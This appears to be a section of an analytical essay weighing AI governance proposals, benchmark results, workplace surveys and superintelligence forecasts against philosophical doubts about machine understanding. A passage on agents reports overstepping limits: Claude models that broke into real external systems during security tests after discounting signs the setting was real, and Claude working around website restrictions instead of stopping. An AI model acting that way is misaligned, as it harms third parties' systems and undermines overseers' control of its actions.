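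Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September and gave details in November in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He proposed that the law require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, but he opposes a general pause.

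David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). The term means that an industry gets rules written to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. The suspicion is fair for testing and paperwork, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one, but it is less convincing for the waiting period, which would hold back the leading company most. Even a self-serving rule may be a good one. Lassègue would object instead that a handful of companies should not draft the terms on which the public governs them.

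Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a third position in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume this will lead to superintelligence. In their view, AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the machines can do. They want institutional reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

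This position would suit Lassègue better than denying that machines can be very capable. It gives courts and public bodies the importance he thinks they have, and it does not depend on any thesis about signs. Its weakness is that a legislature may need years to reform a court system, so if AI research accelerates sharply, the reform may come too late.

The political and technical dangers also overlap. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and economies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and officials. As AI takes over those roles, people could gradually lose their influence without any machine rebelling. Lassègue's court is a small example of this. A justice ministry that has dismissed its clerks and sorts every case by software cannot easily switch the software off when it discovers a fault, because nobody left knows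 how to do the work.

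## What tests, incidents, surveys and forecasts show

One machine that does a task is enough to refute the claim that no machine ever will. Longo made such a claim when he said that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction, and machines have since produced them. Lassègue's central claim is that a device which only rewrites marks understands nothing. This claim is not about performance, so no test score can count against it.

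Many common beliefs combine claims about minds with claims that researchers can test. People who say that machines lack common sense seem to be talking about minds, but their evidence is usually silly mistakes, which researchers can count. Andler and Khamassi, a philosopher and a specialist in robot learning, address a similar confusion about "general" AI by separating three definitions. The weakest, which they take from a 2023 article by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, covers any information task that people can do, describe in ordinary language and score. A stronger definition requires a general AI to do everything human intelligence can do, and the strongest requires it to be the same kind of thing as human intelligence. Tests can show that a machine meets the weakest definition, but not that it meets the strongest. Andler thinks the weakest definition leaves out much of human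 intelligence, because people have to handle situations as well as solve problems.

It is unconfirmed whether Lassègue's short book predicts that machines will never do particular tasks. His longer book with Longo came out in March 2025, before almost all of the results that are now relevant to these beliefs.

### Hard questions and easy ones

In December 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Each answer is an exact number of about 20 digits or more, so a machine cannot guess it. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on mathematical discovery with AI, models solved 2 per cent at first, and people expected them to stay below 5 per cent for years. Within months they reached 10 to 25 per cent, and the organisers moved to harder problems. Scores on these were indistinguishable from zero in April 2025, but by the summer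 of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached 90 per cent.

A correct number does not show how a machine found it, and the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers. New theorems are better evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic published "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT". An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm with no human input. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each linking three yes-or-no choices, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The question is whether any combination of choices meets all the conditions.

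With n choices there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 choices. Better methods had reduced this number, but the exponent still grew in proportion to n, and many results in computer science relied on the assumption that it always would. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough problems it falls below any fixed fraction of n, such as a tenth or a hundredth. This does not affect Turing's 1936 limit, because a computer could always solve 3-SAT by trying every combination.

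Andler and Khamassi say people would recognise an AI far more powerful than today's by two signs. It would give them correct solutions they could not have found themselves, and they could not imagine how it had found them. The 3-SAT algorithm comes close to meeting the first condition, since decades of human work had not produced it, but it fails the second. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's refutation of the same assumption. People had also posed the question, and Andler and Khamassi count finding new and interesting problems as a part of intelligence that tests neglect. Readers also cannot tell from a published success how many similar attempts failed.

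Andler and Khamassi point out that success on hard problems is a fairly good guide to success on easy ones in people, but not in AI. Writing in October 2025, they cited a question that asks how long thirty shirts take to dry in the sun if five shirts take five hours. ChatGPT answered thirty hours. They put the average error rate of language models at around 20 per cent, but said it varied enormously with the model and the task.

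Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers started from questions that some model had got wrong and grouped them into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across a family, their average fell to 85.8 per cent.

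Occasional errors would account for most of that fall. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). The five best models also gave at least one right answer in every family of questions, so there was no type they always failed. The old belief that machines have no common sense now needs restating as a complaint about reliability, mostly in vision, which accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped much less with vision than with text. Because the researchers chose questions that a model had got wrong, the error rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower.

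The trouble with pictures might seem to support Longo's view that sense begins with an organism acting in space. Andler and Khamassi similarly argue that AI needs some physical experience to learn what they call intuitive physics. They ask whether a 120-kilogram man could carry a solid eight-seat table by himself with a ten-litre pot of water on it. He could not, even if he were strong enough, because the table would tip.

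*FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, gave mixed results. On images of real scenes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category, but people did better than all the base models on simulated scenes. People were also poor at taking movement into account, answering 84 per cent of questions correctly when the movement left the answer unchanged but only 68.5 per cent when it changed the answer. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions, but it counts against the idea that only a creature with a body can judge distances well. It does not settle whether the model understands what distance is, which remains a question for Lassègue and the functionalists.

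### How long a task a machine can finish

Short questions are a poor test of how well an AI model can work alone for hours. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures this ability with a "time horizon", which Kwa, West and colleagues proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. For example, a model has a time horizon of two hours if it completes nine in ten of the tasks that take people ten minutes, half of those that take two hours and one in ten of those that take two days. The model itself may finish much sooner than people do.

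The best horizon was then about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that by November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the horizon would grow tenfold to about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks. In software, at least, a machine no longer needs a person to direct each step.

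The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. In January 2026 METR (2026) had enlarged its task set to 228, but only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

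Equal steps on METR's graph also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks hardly differ in difficulty for them. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Past progress through the easier range can make later progress look more certain than it is.

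A bigger difficulty is that the tasks have answers a computer can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when quality is a matter of judgement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's own tests gave similar results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

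In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. At the OpenAI ratio, a model forecast to manage a 40-hour task would in practice manage one of little more than an hour. Some of the gap may come from staff giving AI the tasks they find hardest, but the gap is too large to ignore. It also fits METR's findings about judgement, since everyday work often involves goals that nobody has stated exactly.

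### Agents that went beyond their tests

Andler and Khamassi distinguish "original" from "derived" autonomy, which is close to the distinction between philosophical and operational autonomy. Their example is an unmanned submarine sent to recover an object from a wreck. The submarine works out its own route and movements, but an operator chose the mission. They say philosophers have tried without success to stop engineers from calling such machines autonomous.

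They also describe an intermediate case. Some robots now choose their own subgoals, while people still set the final goal. This can be necessary, for example when a robot has to leave a maze whose exit is to the north but the only path first runs a long way south. If its designers reward it for getting closer to the exit, it will avoid the path it needs. Researchers solved this problem by also rewarding robots for trying new routes, and the robots then found ways out that their designers had not thought of.

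In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real external systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued with the task. Anthropic judged this behavior reckless and misaligned, but found no attempt to conceal it.

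People had set the final goal each time, so nothing in these incidents suggests original autonomy. The harm came from the intermediate steps, which the models chose. The incidents support Andler and Khamassi's statement that AI can already do harm without a high degree of autonomy, where they mention military robots that injured or killed people by mistake. Earlier, they suggest that an AI would seem truly dangerous only if it were fully autonomous.

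Four cases cannot show how often this happens without a count of similar tests that went as planned. The testers had also asked the models to attack computers, so the cases are poor evidence about agents given harmless tasks. "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", a second Anthropic report (October 2026), is more relevant to such agents. It describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. This behavior looks more like carelessness combined with too much access than like the AI risk narrative, in which machines resist correction. That narrative would have had stronger support if an agent had hidden its actions.

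### Paid work and the workplace

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the common practice of sharing METR's graph online to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, although the graph mainly measures software tasks.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests replacement more directly. It gives AI agents freelance projects that professionals had done for pay, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

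The claim that AI could not do such freelance work was true in late 2025 but soon became outdated. The best model still falls short on nearly six projects in ten, and freelance projects are simpler than most jobs because they come with a written brief and end with a product someone can judge. An employee often has to find out what the client really wants, and is still responsible for the result a year later.

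Survey results are much less dramatic. Gallup reported in "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026) that 53 per cent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it daily. In McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before.

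Neither survey counts lost jobs. Gallup's figures cover only employed people, so they leave out anyone who lost a job to AI and has not found another. A company that dismissed half its translators and spent the savings on software could truthfully tell McKinsey that its profits had not changed. Still, if AI had already taken over most office work, daily use would probably be far above 16 per cent.

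The freelance scores and the surveys can both be right. McKinsey published its results three months before the 41.3 per cent score, and companies take time to reorganise around a new tool. Errors also accumulate over a long job. A system that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time completes a 20-step job without an error only about 54 per cent of the time. An agent that checks its own work will do better, but an employer may still want a person to look at everything. Andler and Khamassi say that in medicine AI provides tools for professionals, not professionals, and they think the prediction that radiologists would disappear was wrong. The surveys so far fit their view, but the freelance score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year, which is a reason not to assume that this will last.

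None of these figures helps with Lassègue's question about which decisions, such as court rulings, people ought to hand over.

### Forecasts of superintelligence

In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The range reflects differences among the group's members. These figures are informed judgements based on the evidence, not measurements like METR's tests of whether a program runs.

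The group's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, which is how Good's intelligence explosion would begin. Five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mainly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, though METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the estimate on trust, and a doubling of speed does not show that each further step will be quicker than the last.

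Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. The people who expected FrontierMath to stay difficult for AI for years were much too cautious. By contrast, Naam calculates that task lengths in the AI Futures Project's original AI 2027 scenario were over 100 times those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data.

A forecaster's own corrections can mislead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March this already felt much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours. That model's uncertainty range was 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR's best figure for public models was 27 hours, close to her first guess, though on a harder set of tasks.

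The AI Futures Project's forecast has a date, so events can count against it. But one outcome will reveal little about who forecasts well. If the event happens, that favours a person who said 65 per cent over one who said 35 per cent by a factor of less than two, and if it doesn't, the other person is favoured equally. A missed date would show that superintelligence was late, not that it is impossible. If superintelligence did arrive, it would refute anyone who says that machines will never reach that level, but people might still argue about whether it had happened. "Virtually all tasks" includes designing a good experiment and judging a philosophical argument, and no automatic check can settle who did those better.
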